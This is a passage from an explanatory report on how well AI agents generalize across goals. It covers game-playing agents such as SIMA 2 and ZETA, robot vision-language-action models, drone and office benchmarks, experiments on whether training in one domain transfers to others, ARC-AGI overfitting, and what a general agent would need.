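### Following instructions in 3D games

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, plays 3D games from the same screen image that a person sees. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks the agent to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato. The agent, a small Gemini model, receives this sentence along with recent video frames. It first writes a note that the red house down the street must be the target, then a line of text in a fixed format, which ordinary software converts into key presses and mouse movements. The agent repeats this process as new frames arrive.

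The model learned to do this mostly from recordings of people playing. In some recordings, one person gave instructions and another followed them, so each instruction came before the actions it caused. The team then used reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program could check. This training was essential, because without it the same small Gemini model succeeded at 3.2% of tasks in the training games, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%. The training also lowered SIMA 2's scores relative to the original model, by 15% on a mathematics test and 20% on a science test. The team calls this loss minor, but a 20% drop is large for a system meant to be general.

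SIMA 2 performed nearly as well as experienced human players in the games it trained on. The team also tested it on two games it had not been trained to play: Minecraft and ASKA, a Viking survival game. It completed 26 of 50 kinds of Minecraft task at least some of the time, while its predecessor completed only two. ASKA is the better test of how it handles an unfamiliar game, because a language model's training data contains much less about ASKA, which came out in 2024, than about Minecraft.

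People new to these games succeeded at about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of the ASKA tasks on their first attempts. The SIMA Team concludes that its agent's initial performance is approaching theirs. But comparing first attempts favours the agent most, because people learned the controls and the layout within two or three tasks. People often failed because they ran out of time, while the agent more often failed because it explored badly. The agent also has only a short memory of its recent actions.

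SIMA 2 can improve in a new game through further training, without human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposes tasks, SIMA 2 attempts them, another Gemini model scores videos of the attempts, and SIMA 2 trains on the results. On a fixed set of tasks in the game ASKA, the agent passed fewer than a quarter at first and all of them after several rounds, when its average score exceeded that of people with hours of practice. Those scores came from a Gemini model, so they are weaker evidence than a check by the game itself. In a separate test, though, an agent trained this way got as far as building a shelter within an hour, much further than the original SIMA 2.

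Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University who did not work on SIMA 2, called it an interesting result. In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, he described playing in real time from images alone as "hard mode". SIMA 2 was still Google DeepMind's current agent of this kind in August 2026. That month, in *From Atari to EVE Online*, Moufarek and Bolton (2026) announced plans to study agents in an offline copy of a large online space game.

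### Thinking while the world moves

*ZETA* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the lack of thinking time matters. It divided ten missions of the crime game Grand Theft Auto V into 47 subtasks, which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol played with a virtual gamepad. The model succeeded at 36% of them in real time and at 74%, about twice as many, when the game paused while it was thinking. Both figures are far above the 7.0% of Gemini Pro a year earlier, although the games and tests differ. General models now seem to need less special training before they can control a game character at all.

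Lu and colleagues' own system, ZETA, handles the delay by dividing the work between two models. A fast model with about 9 billion parameters processes the screen five times a second. Each time, it chooses the gamepad inputs for a fifth of a second of play, starting a fifth of a second later, so it computes its next inputs while the game carries out the previous ones. A slower language model tracks the mission and updates the fast model's instructions. ZETA succeeded in 66% of its attempts, but only after training on about 4,000 hours of people playing the same game. It also didn't play entirely in real time, because the game pauses whenever the slower model reconsiders the current objective.

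Several of these agents struggle with moving targets. ZETA lost a man it was chasing on foot through a bus depot. SIMA 2 struggles with combat and with hunting, where it has to chase any deer that gets away. *GameWAM* (2026) describes an agent that learned to play Minecraft and then played VoxeLibre, a similar game, without further training. The agent succeeded in 59% of episodes overall, 85% of those where it had to chop down a tree, and 10% of those where it had to kill a cow. It has time to correct a bad approach to a tree because the tree stays where it is.

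Unlimited thinking time didn't bring earlier models up to human level. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 170 tasks in 34 browser games that paused while the model decided what to do. The best model succeeded at 21% of tasks, compared with 55% for novice players and 77% for experts. Models often got partway through a task before failing, and they were especially weak at timing and navigation. These models date from early 2026 or before, but *Apprentice* (November 2026) found the same weakness in newer ones. No general model it tested succeeded more than 5% of the time at Chrome Dino or Cubefield, two fast games about dodging obstacles. A model trained on demonstrations from programs written to play the games reached 90% and 82.5%, so a fairly ordinary training method can supply the missing skill for one game at a time.

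### From camera images to motor commands

Most general-purpose robots now run on a *vision-language-action model*. Unlike the zero-shot humanoid controllers, this kind of model takes its goal as a sentence, such as "put a watering can in the green bin on the bottom shelf."

1. The robot sends the model its latest camera images and the instruction.
2. The part of the model that began as an ordinary language model connects the words to the images. It has to recognise a watering can and tell the green bin from the others.
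3. A second part produces a *chunk*, a short sequence of motor commands for the next moments of movement.
4. The robot carries out the chunk while the model uses newer images to prepare the next one.

In π0.7, a model from the startup Physical Intelligence, the language part has 4 billion parameters and the part that generates movements has 860 million, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Both are far smaller than the leading language models, partly because a robot can't wait long for its next command. In 2025, the company developed a method that lets larger models keep up. While the robot carries out one chunk of movements, the model works on the next, treating the movements the robot is about to make as fixed so that the two chunks join smoothly.

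A model like this handles one step at a time. For longer jobs, a slower reasoning model can set its subgoals. The work is split this way because a model large enough to plan well is still too slow to control the body directly. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2 plans the steps, passes each one to a vision-language-action model and can look things up with Google Search, as Hansen and Xu explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*. It also detects when a step is finished, and tries again if the step fails. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that robots can now complete tasks lasting several minutes in this way. ZETA divides the work in the same way, and the SIMA Team also experimented with having Gemini Pro give SIMA 2 its instructions.

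### New rooms, new tasks and new bodies

A robot can face several kinds of novelty, and success with one is weak evidence of success with the others. The companies that built the models reported the results below without outside evaluation, and companies choose which tasks to show.

**New rooms and objects.** Every home has different things in different places. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) argues that coping with this is a bigger challenge for robots than agility or dexterity. The company showed π0.5 cleaning kitchens and bedrooms it had never seen, which tested familiar goals and movements in new surroundings.

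**New tasks.** Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes the "first signs" of a model recombining skills from different tasks to solve new problems, such as using an unfamiliar kitchen appliance. In the main example, a robot puts a sweet potato into an air fryer. According to The Machine Herald's *Physical Intelligence Unveils π0.7, a Steerable Robot Foundation Model* (2026), an AI-written article, the robot succeeded 5% of the time at first and 95% after a person coached it in plain language. If those figures are right, the robot could already make the necessary movements but couldn't reliably choose which to make when, and the coach therefore did much of the planning. TokenFeed's *One Robot, Every Task* reports that the training data contained two relevant episodes, so the task wasn't entirely new.

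**New bodies.** π0.7 also folded T-shirts with a pair of industrial arms after learning to fold on much smaller, hobby-grade ones. TokenFeed reports that it succeeded 80% of the time, about as often as people using those arms for the first time. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026), the model had trained on other tasks with the industrial arms, but never on folding. Only the combination of arms and task was new. That is still useful, because a company with ten robots and a hundred tasks might otherwise have to record a thousand sets of demonstrations. Controlling a robot the model has never used is harder. Parada reports that the smallest Gemini Robotics model can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, but gives no success rates.

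Robots as a group can do far more than any one of these models. According to Anthropic's index of US job tasks, robots can already do three quarters of the physical tasks, though mostly in limited settings, and are competitive on cost for just 0.3%. The three-quarters figure combines many specialised machines, each pursuing its own kind of goal, so it shows what engineers can automate but little about how general any one robot is.

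### Language models in charge of machines

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) was Andon Labs' first test of general language models on physical goals that didn't require them to control each motor. It gave the models a robot vacuum cleaner and chores related to delivering butter in an office. They only had to decide where to go and what to do there, so that the test could measure high-level decisions separately from motor skill. The best model scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. Most of the difference must have come from understanding the situation, since driving a vacuum cleaner takes little dexterity. The models are from October 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

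In a newer test, Drone-Bench, a model must write a program, in five parts, to make a small drone find a particular person in an office and follow them.

| Part | What the program has to do | Best model's best run |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct | Turn videos of the office into a 3D model and a map of obstacles | About 47% of the baseline |
| Localize | Work out from the camera view where the drone is on the map | Reaches the baseline |
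| Navigate | Plan a path between rooms and correct for imprecise controls | Reaches the baseline |
| Detect | Find the person from a photo of their face | Reaches the baseline |
| Follow | Keep the person in view at a steady distance | Reaches the baseline |

Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* reports results for 15 models from three developers. The baseline is the performance of programs that Andon Labs' staff, who are not full-time roboticists, wrote with the help of coding agents. Claude Fable 5 did best. In one run, it used the lines between the floor tiles to work out the tilt of the drone's camera to within four degrees. The table shows its best results over repeated runs, but on average it reached the baseline in only three of the five parts. The results are more independent than a robot company's demonstrations because Andon Labs ran all the tests itself and Anthropic, though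 it advised on the design, had no access to the benchmark.

In Andon Labs' tests on a real drone, Fable 5's programs followed a person more closely than the baseline programs did, but they couldn't get the drone from one room to another. Errors in the map carried over into later steps, and the drone flew into a wall that the program had identified as a doorway. Anthropic and Andon Labs say that the map is the only missing part, and that the whole task will suddenly be within reach once it is solved. That may be too optimistic for reliable flight, given how much Fable 5's results varied between runs. The test was also limited to slow flight in one office with few people. The newest models tested date from mid-2026, so later ones may do somewhat better.

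One reader objected that the task is overstructured, because a person would walk in and start looking instead of mapping the building first. In *Should we be worried about how good AI is getting at coding*, Drone-Bench's makers replied that they had tried letting models steer step by step, with commands such as "go forward 3m", but the models steered very badly and the drone was too slow to follow anyone. Drone-Bench therefore mainly shows that a model can reach a physical goal by programming, one of its strongest skills. This works when the model can write down a method in advance, which would be much harder for a task like folding whatever happens to be in a laundry basket.

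### How much data does a new physical goal need?

A language model agent often needs only a new sentence to start on a new goal, while a model that controls a body may need anywhere from no new data to thousands of hours of it. A model such as π0.5 may need no new data to tidy an unfamiliar bedroom, because it has practised tidying other rooms. A model may also need none to do a familiar task on a familiar robot, even if that robot has never done the task. For a new sequence of familiar movements, a person may need to talk the robot through it. A model typically needs up to 200 examples to control a new two-armed robot. ZETA needed 4,000 hours of data for one game, about 1,200 of them with added notes on the player's goals and plans.

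Businesses that want dependable results still expect to collect their own data. When Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers in October 2026, its service let them upload data, fine-tune a model on it and run the result. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) says its general models substantially reduce the data needed for a new task, environment or robot, but the company still adapts them to each application.

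Practice could replace some of the demonstrations, as it did for SIMA 2 in ASKA. But many copies of a game can run at once and restart after every mistake, whereas a robot has to make each attempt in real time, and someone has to pick up what it drops. If a demonstration takes a minute, 200 of them take more than three hours. That is worthwhile for a factory that will repeat the task a million times, but someone who wants a single shelf put up would finish sooner by doing it themselves.

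## Does training on some goals improve performance on others?

A robot may need hundreds of demonstrations to learn a new task, and language model agents also get much of their skill from training on particular kinds of task. Developers have to train for each kind of goal separately unless training on one also improves performance on others. Three claims on this subject are easy to confuse, and each needs different evidence.

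| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Models that are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others | Many models' scores on many tests |
| Training on one kind of task improves another | The same model before and after that training, with nothing else changed |
| A model can handle a kind of goal that was absent from its training | A test unlike anything in the training data, and knowledge of what the data contained |

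### Why benchmark scores rise together

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the shared element the general factor. Language models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (late 2025) looked for weighted sums of benchmark scores that explain as much of the variation between models as possible, and one sum explained about half. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so a model that scores highly on it is good at most things. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also found that scores rise together, using 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks.

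Epoch AI's analysis also found a second, much smaller factor of borderline statistical significance. Models that score high on it are good at agent tasks, such as operating a computer, but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI named the factor "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. A similar split has persisted into 2026, with GPT-6 Astra ahead in mathematics and Claude Fable 5.1 ahead in software engineering.

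In a later analysis, Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for two in different categories. Models' rankings in mathematics therefore predict their rankings in coding almost as well as another coding test would.

None of this shows that training in mathematics improves coding. Suppose a company has one team train its models to write poetry and another train them in accounting. The models score 20 in poetry and 25 in accounting in the first year, 45 and 50 in the second, and 70 and 75 in the third. The scores correlate perfectly even if neither team's work helped the other's.

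Real benchmark data has the same problem, because newer models have had more training of every kind. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which inflates the correlations. Some of the data covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Similarly, if you tested toddlers and adults together, vocabulary, arithmetic and throwing distance would all correlate strongly, mostly because of age.

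### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

Researchers can only test whether training in mathematics helps with anything else by training a model on mathematics alone. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, using two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters. They trained one by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct final answers, and the other to imitate worked solutions that a larger model had written for the same problems.

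| Test (% correct) | Before | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Questions about a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |

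Both copies improved about equally at mathematics, science and planning. But imitation made the model much worse at programming and following instructions, while reinforcement learning did not. Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 published reasoning models from other teams. Most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved elsewhere, and the training method predicted transfer better than the model's size or family did.

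A likely reason is that reinforcement learning changes the model less. The model writes its own attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely, so the model stays close to how it already writes. Imitation pushes it towards another model's wording, including wording that has nothing to do with mathematics. When Huan and colleagues compared word probabilities before and after training, reinforcement learning had mainly shifted logical connectives such as "but" and "so", whereas imitation had also shifted many irrelevant words.

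The gains in the table probably overstate how much reasoning transferred. A purely pretrained model often fails to answer in the form a test expects, and this model's 10% score on simple questions about a conversation suggests that it had this problem. Training on any subject would fix some of these failures if it rewarded clearly stated answers.

Other researchers found no benefit outside the trained subject. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), they tested a model at intervals during reinforcement learning on mathematics. After 100 steps, its accuracy had risen 1.74 percentage points on mathematics and fallen 0.31 points on other subjects, and the gap widened as training continued.

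Whether training on one field improves performance on another also depends on the field being tested. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, 2025) collected problems in six fields: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and reading tables. For each field, they trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model and one of a 32-billion-parameter model on 3,000 problems, then tested every copy on all six fields. Performance on mathematics, programming and science improved even when the training came from another field, but performance on the other three improved substantially only when the model was trained on that same field.

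Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining explains the difference. Web text contains a lot of mathematics, code and science, so a model already has relevant abilities that training on almost any reasoning task can bring out. Web text contains far fewer logic puzzles, so the model has to learn those skills from scratch.

Their comparison with other teams' models supports this. Two models trained mainly on mathematics scored 1.0% and 0.6% on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. A model with the same starting point but trained on all six fields, including zebra puzzles, scored 39.4%. But on two general tests outside the six fields, it did slightly worse than a rival trained mostly on science and mathematics (35.8% against 39.6%, and 18.6% against 19.8%). At this size, the wider training improved the fields it covered without a clear benefit beyond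 them. The 32-billion-parameter version did somewhat better than its rivals on those two tests, scoring 55.5% and 34.3% against 55.3% and 28.8% for the best of them.

Training on harder problems can also reduce transfer to other domains. When Cheng and colleagues replaced a mixture of mathematics problems with mostly hard ones, the smaller model's score on a mathematics contest rose from 52.1% to 58.4%, but its score on a basic programming test fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

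### Learning to reason from games

Games are a stricter test of transfer because they have little in common with school subjects. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models by having them play noughts and crosses, a tiny version of poker and a simple trading game against themselves, with winning as the only reward. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests of mathematics and other academic reasoning rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training on poker alone raised it to 43.4%. The researchers found that some habits in the model's game reasoning, such as working through cases one by one and calculating expected values, also appeared in its mathematics.

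Results vary greatly between models, though. The same training improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by only 2.0 points. *Stratagem* (2026) also argues that ordinary self-play tends to teach tricks specific to one game, and proposes giving more weight to games where the model's reasoning could apply elsewhere.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, tested whether more games would help. A language model wrote 26 new two-player games, and automatic checks confirmed that the code matched the rules. With the original three, this made 29 families of games, each with many variants. A large model then played these games against itself, and smaller models learned by imitating its reasoning and moves. For Qwen3-4B-Base, which averaged 45.5% on 13 reasoning tests beforehand, equal amounts of training data gave these results:

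| What the small model imitated | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moves only, with the reasoning removed | 28.8% |
| Reasoning in the three original games | 60.6% |
| Reasoning on logic, tracking and mathematics problems | 60.8% |
| Reasoning in the larger set of games | 62.5% |

Further self-play with reinforcement learning raised the last figure to 64.9%. Most of the improvement thus came from imitating a stronger model's reasoning, and the subject of that reasoning hardly mattered. The games even helped more with mathematics than the problem set did, although 43% of that set was competition mathematics. The small model seems to have learned a general way of working through a problem, which is a form of transfer that a model can gain from only once.

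Training on a wider variety of games helped more than training on more recorded games. With the amount of data fixed, going from 4 families of games to 23 raised the average score from 59.1% to 63.5%. With all 29 families, the score stopped improving after about 1,000 recorded games. Mistral-Nemo, a model from a different developer, was the exception. Its score started at 43.1%, fell to 42.7% after it was trained to imitate play in the three original games, and reached 47.9% with the larger set and 53.7% with the ordinary problems.

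### New skills or better use of old ones?

It is surprising that training on a toy version of poker could make a model better at contest mathematics. Perhaps the model already had the ability and almost any training would have brought it out.

Experiments with random rewards make this plausible. Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems but rewarded its answers at random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that the model's accuracy on the MATH-500 test still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

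Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blame *contamination*, meaning the model had seen the test problems during pretraining. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 3.8%. Neither model could complete any problem word for word on a newer test. Wu and colleagues then generated random arithmetic problems that could not have been in any training data. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement on these problems.

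*Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, because studies have used different prompts, models and settings. A rival explanation is that the training algorithm amplifies whatever a model already tends to do, such as reasoning in the style of computer code. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) similarly proposes that random rewards reinforce useful behaviour if the model can already produce it. One of its experiments used strings of random tokens in place of problems, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem.

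This weakens many studies of transfer, since they often use Qwen models and popular mathematics tests, but it doesn't account for all their results. Wu and colleagues found hardly any sign that Qwen2.5 models had memorised the Minerva Math test, and poker training raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on that test from 29.4% to 42.4%. Although the later Qwen3 models could have memorised more, memorised answers are unlikely to explain the whole gain. The poker training may have brought out an existing ability instead of teaching a new one.

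Giving the original model many attempts at each problem can show whether training added a new skill. If it eventually solves everything the trained model solves, training has mainly made good answers more frequent. Cheng and colleagues found this for their smaller model on contest mathematics, where the original caught up at 64 attempts per problem. It did not catch up on zebra puzzles, so training there seems to have added a new skill, but that skill came from practising zebra puzzles rather than another subject.

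If someone only wants a goal reached, it doesn't matter whether training taught the model an ability or uncovered one it already had. But training that only uncovers abilities can't help a model reach goals that require abilities it lacks.

### Agents in unfamiliar environments

Answering test questions is different from pursuing a goal over many steps. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train each agent in one of five text environments, then tested it in all five. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and SearchQA involves answering questions with a search engine. TextCraft involves crafting items as in Minecraft, ALFWorld consists of household chores, and BabyAI is a simple grid world. The table shows success rates for the 7-billion-parameter model.

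| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6% | 31.2% | 33.6% | 26.6% | 67.0% |
| WebShop | **86.5%** | 33.3% | 40.8% | 24.1% | 79.2% |
| SearchQA | 47.1% | **46.1%** | 35.3% | 16.8% | 80.3% |
| TextCraft | 38.3% | 32.2% | **80.9%** | 31.5% | 78.0% |
| ALFWorld | 34.3% | 29.6% | 36.1% | **92.0%** | 72.9% |
| BabyAI | 10.3% | 29.4% | 39.3% | 28.1% | **88.8%** |

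Agents improved by an average of 41 points in the environment they trained in (bold) and by 3.4 points in the others. Skills carried over very well within one environment. Training only on the easy WebShop tasks raised success on the hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. In environments the agents hadn't trained in, performance improved in 15 of 20 cases, but usually only slightly.

In the exceptions, the agent carried over a skill or a habit from its training task. Training on SearchQA added 18 points on WebShop, because both require good search queries. The untrained agent pasted the entire instruction into the shop's search bar, while the trained one searched for the key details. Training on BabyAI cut success on WebShop to about a third of its original level. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent had come to depend on that list.

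In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta got worse results with a different model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and a simulated science laboratory, and trained two versions of the model in one environment at a time. In 16 of 18 comparisons, training made the agent worse in an environment it hadn't trained in. For example, training on WebShop cut success at ALFWorld's household chores from 25.8% to 10.8%. The same pair of environments produced only a small drop in Xi and colleagues' study, so the outcome depends on the model and training procedure as well as the tasks.

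Surface similarity was a poor predictor of which training would help. Both the laboratory and ALFWorld involve fetching and using objects, but agents trained on Sokoban did better in the laboratory than agents trained on ALFWorld (13.0% versus 10.0%). Liu, Guan and colleagues suggest that training preserves other abilities best when the agent has to read a lot of information and plan many steps. Their conclusion is tentative because it rests on only four environments.

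They tested part of it by adding irrelevant details to what the agent read, such as a remark that the wall was blue. In most cases this reduced the losses in other environments. Agents trained on WebShop completed 17.8% of the household chores instead of 10.8%, still below the 25.8% they completed before that training. The extra text may work much as moving the coin did in CoinRun, by making it harder to succeed with a habit that fits only one setting.

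Their two starting points also show that results depend strongly on which tasks a model has already practised. One version had first studied recorded examples of shopping, chores and laboratory work. When both versions then trained on WebShop, success at chores fell by 22% in the prepared version and by 58% in the other. But on Sokoban, which the preparation had not covered, the prepared version lost 36% of its success rate, while the other gained 2%.

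Training in several environments avoids much of the damage. Xi and colleagues found that an agent could learn WebShop and then TextCraft with almost no loss on WebShop (86.5% before and 86.3% after). Training in two environments could also help more with a third than training in one. WebShop alone added 7 points on TextCraft, while WebShop followed by another environment added 10 to 16. But none of this training reliably helped with ALFWorld, which returns "Nothing happens" after every invalid action and so gives an agent new to it little to learn from.

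All these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, which are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Training may transfer more in larger models. However, Cheng and colleagues saw nearly the same pattern at 7 and 32 billion parameters, and training Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 to play games lowered its scores in mathematics and science.

### Was the kind of goal really new?

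The best evidence of generality would be a model succeeding at a new kind of goal without training on it. François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test for this. In the first two versions, the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the official test puzzles are private, so a model can't simply memorise the answers.

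*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) concluded that models had nonetheless begun to overfit to these puzzles. The test presents each grid as a table of digits and mentions neither ARC-AGI nor colours. Yet Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, using the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to those digits. The model had evidently seen many puzzles of this type. The organisers couldn't tell whether its developer had trained on them deliberately, or how much this exposure had raised its score.

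Knowing the colours doesn't reveal the rule of a private puzzle, but training on similar puzzles can help a model solve it. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a model can repeatedly generate new puzzles of the same type, solve them, check its solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, most private ones will resemble something the model has already solved. The test then measures adaptation to new problems much less than its designers intended, even though no answers have leaked.

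Training on similar puzzles is common in open research. The winning team in the 2025 ARC Prize competition relied heavily on generated puzzles and scored 24%. Cheng and colleagues included several thousand ARC-style puzzles in their logic problems, but their two models scored only 3.3% and 7.6% on ARC-AGI. Such training seems to need far more examples, a stronger model or both to work well.

ARC-AGI-3's interactive games were meant to make the benchmark novel again, and the best scores on them rose from under 1% to 100% during 2026. Outsiders don't know how much of this came from practice on similar games, but *GameSmith* shows that language models can now write and check new games automatically. If the systems practiced only on the public games, they must have learned something fairly general, such as how to test a control and record the result, because the hidden games mostly work differently.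 That would be transfer, but only from one set of unfamiliar puzzle games to another.

Small models such as Claude Haiku 5.5 do far better on the original ARC-AGI puzzles than on the interactive games, which suggests that performance depends on how well training covered similar tasks. But the interactive games also require exploration and memory, which could explain part of the gap.

Chollet and colleagues argue more broadly that current methods can automate a task if the training data covers enough knowledge of the field and there is a way to check the answers. They think human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge in the same way. That contrast is probably too sharp, since people also reason much better in fields they know. But people can usually make a start on an unfamiliar puzzle without having seen thousands like it.

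### Transfer or coverage?

The leading models' wide range of abilities has two possible explanations. Training may build a few abilities that apply almost everywhere, or developers may have trained the models on so many different tasks that most requests resemble something in the training data. Epoch AI calls these possibilities the "deep" and "contingent" worlds, and notes that benchmark scores look much the same in both.

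The early success of language models is evidence that training on some tasks can improve performance on others. Models trained on ordinary web text beat specialised systems at many language tasks they had not been trained for. Reinforcement learning on mathematics can also improve programming, and search skills learned by answering questions carried over to shopping.

Other evidence suggests that training mostly improves performance on the kinds of tasks it covers. Epoch AI sees a small sign of this in Anthropic's models, which didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product of the company's focus on agents that write code. Developers are also spending heavily on training environments for particular industries, which would be less worthwhile if a few environments improved performance on everything. The controlled experiments also found large gains on the tasks that researchers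 trained for and small or negative effects on most others.

The two explanations can also work together. In *GameSmith*, training on more families of games improved reasoning test results more for the same amount of data, so wider coverage itself increased transfer. XLand's agents could handle new tasks after training on millions of others, though only inside XLand. The evidence so far suggests that training on a task also helps with similar tasks, and that a system's range grows as these groups of similar tasks begin to overlap, but a goal unlike any of them would still be hard.

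Whether agents generalize or need direct training on each kind of goal matters mostly for rare goals, because developers have good reason to train on common ones. If performance depends mostly on direct training, an agent may handle tax returns and travel bookings very well but struggle with one small museum's record-keeping, because no developer would find it worth building a training environment for that. Progress would also depend on continued spending, since in such a contingent world, Epoch AI writes, every improvement on every benchmark "must be paid for".

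A direct test would remove one kind of task from a model's training. A developer would train two copies of a model in the same way, except that one never sees, say, any negotiation tasks, and then test both on negotiation. The share of the improvement that comes from transfer is:

transfer share = (score without negotiation training − starting score) / (score with it − starting score)

Suppose the model starts at 20% and reaches 80% with full training. If the copy trained without negotiation tasks reaches 70%, the transfer share is 50/60, or 83%. If it reaches 25%, the share is 5/60, or 8%. Dividing Xi and colleagues' average gain in other environments (3.4 points) by the average gain in the training environment (41 points) also gives about 8%. But their agents trained in a single environment, while a leading model trains on many, so its share could be much higher.

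Epoch AI proposes finding a benchmark for something unusual and checking whether scores on it follow models' general capability. Outsiders could run this test, but they can't tell what is unusual for a model without knowing its training data. A correlation also wouldn't show that training on other goals caused the improvement, since newer models have had more of every kind of training. Developers are in a much better position to test this, although even they would have trouble removing every trace of a skill such as negotiation from the pretraining text.

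Academic researchers could try the experiment on a smaller scale. Cheng and colleagues trained models on either one field or all six. Researchers could instead train on five fields and test on the sixth, then repeat this with ten or twenty fields to see whether the transfer share grows as training becomes broader.

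## What would a system need to act on any goal as humans can?

People can start on goals that nobody trained them for, and they often make some progress. Max H's *Steering systems* sketches a search through possible futures, which gives a useful list of what a machine would need to do the same: a set of actions, a world model, an evaluation function that holds the goal, and a planner. Max H also calls the planner a *pruning heuristic* because it discards all but a few of the possible actions. If the goal can be anything, the actions, world model and planner have to work with whatever evaluation function a user supplies.

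### Actions and plans

A system can pursue a goal it can't achieve directly if its available actions lead to it indirectly, such as by earning the money to hire a builder. That is why Max H's world model predicts which new actions become possible, as well as new states. Opening a bank account, for example, makes it possible to pay a supplier.

Current agents can do most of what a person can do at a computer. They are weaker when a task depends on cooperation from websites or other people. For example, bot checks and failed logins blocked agents that were running businesses. Giving agents more permissions would remove some of these obstacles, even if the model did not improve. To pursue a physical goal, an agent must either control a robot or pay a person to do the physical work.

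The sketch relies mainly on a pruning heuristic to narrow the search. If an agent has ten sensible actions at each step and needs 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, far too many to examine. Max H suggests listing about ten broad plans, as a person might, and then keeping only the action that continues each plan at each later step. That leaves about 200 actions to consider. The heuristic also lets the agent abandon a plan that looks hopeless or split a promising one into variants.

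Language models are well suited to this part because they can propose ten plausible plans for almost any goal a person can describe. But the proposals may not be equally good for every goal. Experiments on planning inside networks found partly separate skills that develop at different rates, and weaker models played unfamiliar games as if they were Breakout or Tetris. If the heuristic excludes the right plan at the start, searching among the others won't help.

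Max H's program also carries out actions on many branches at once, so that its predictions don't drift too far from reality. Max H accepts that this works only when the branches don't interfere with each other. An agent can open ten browser tabs, but it can't spend the same $300 on ten different plans or take back an email. For most real goals, the agent has to predict the results of more actions instead of trying them, so it depends heavily on its world model.

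### Why a general agent must contain a world model

Researchers have long disagreed about whether an agent needs a world model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that an agent can behave intelligently just by reacting to what it senses. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent must contain a world model if it can reach a wide range of multi-step goals. Anyone who can watch such an agent choose between goals can work out from its choices how its environment behaves.

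The theorem makes these assumptions about the environment and the agent:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions.
- An action taken in a given state always has the same probabilities of leading to each next state.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the full state, and it always makes the same choice given the same goal and history.

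The simplest goals in the theorem require a certain state or action now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can combine several of these as subgoals in a sequence, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher". It can also include alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. A goal's *depth*, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

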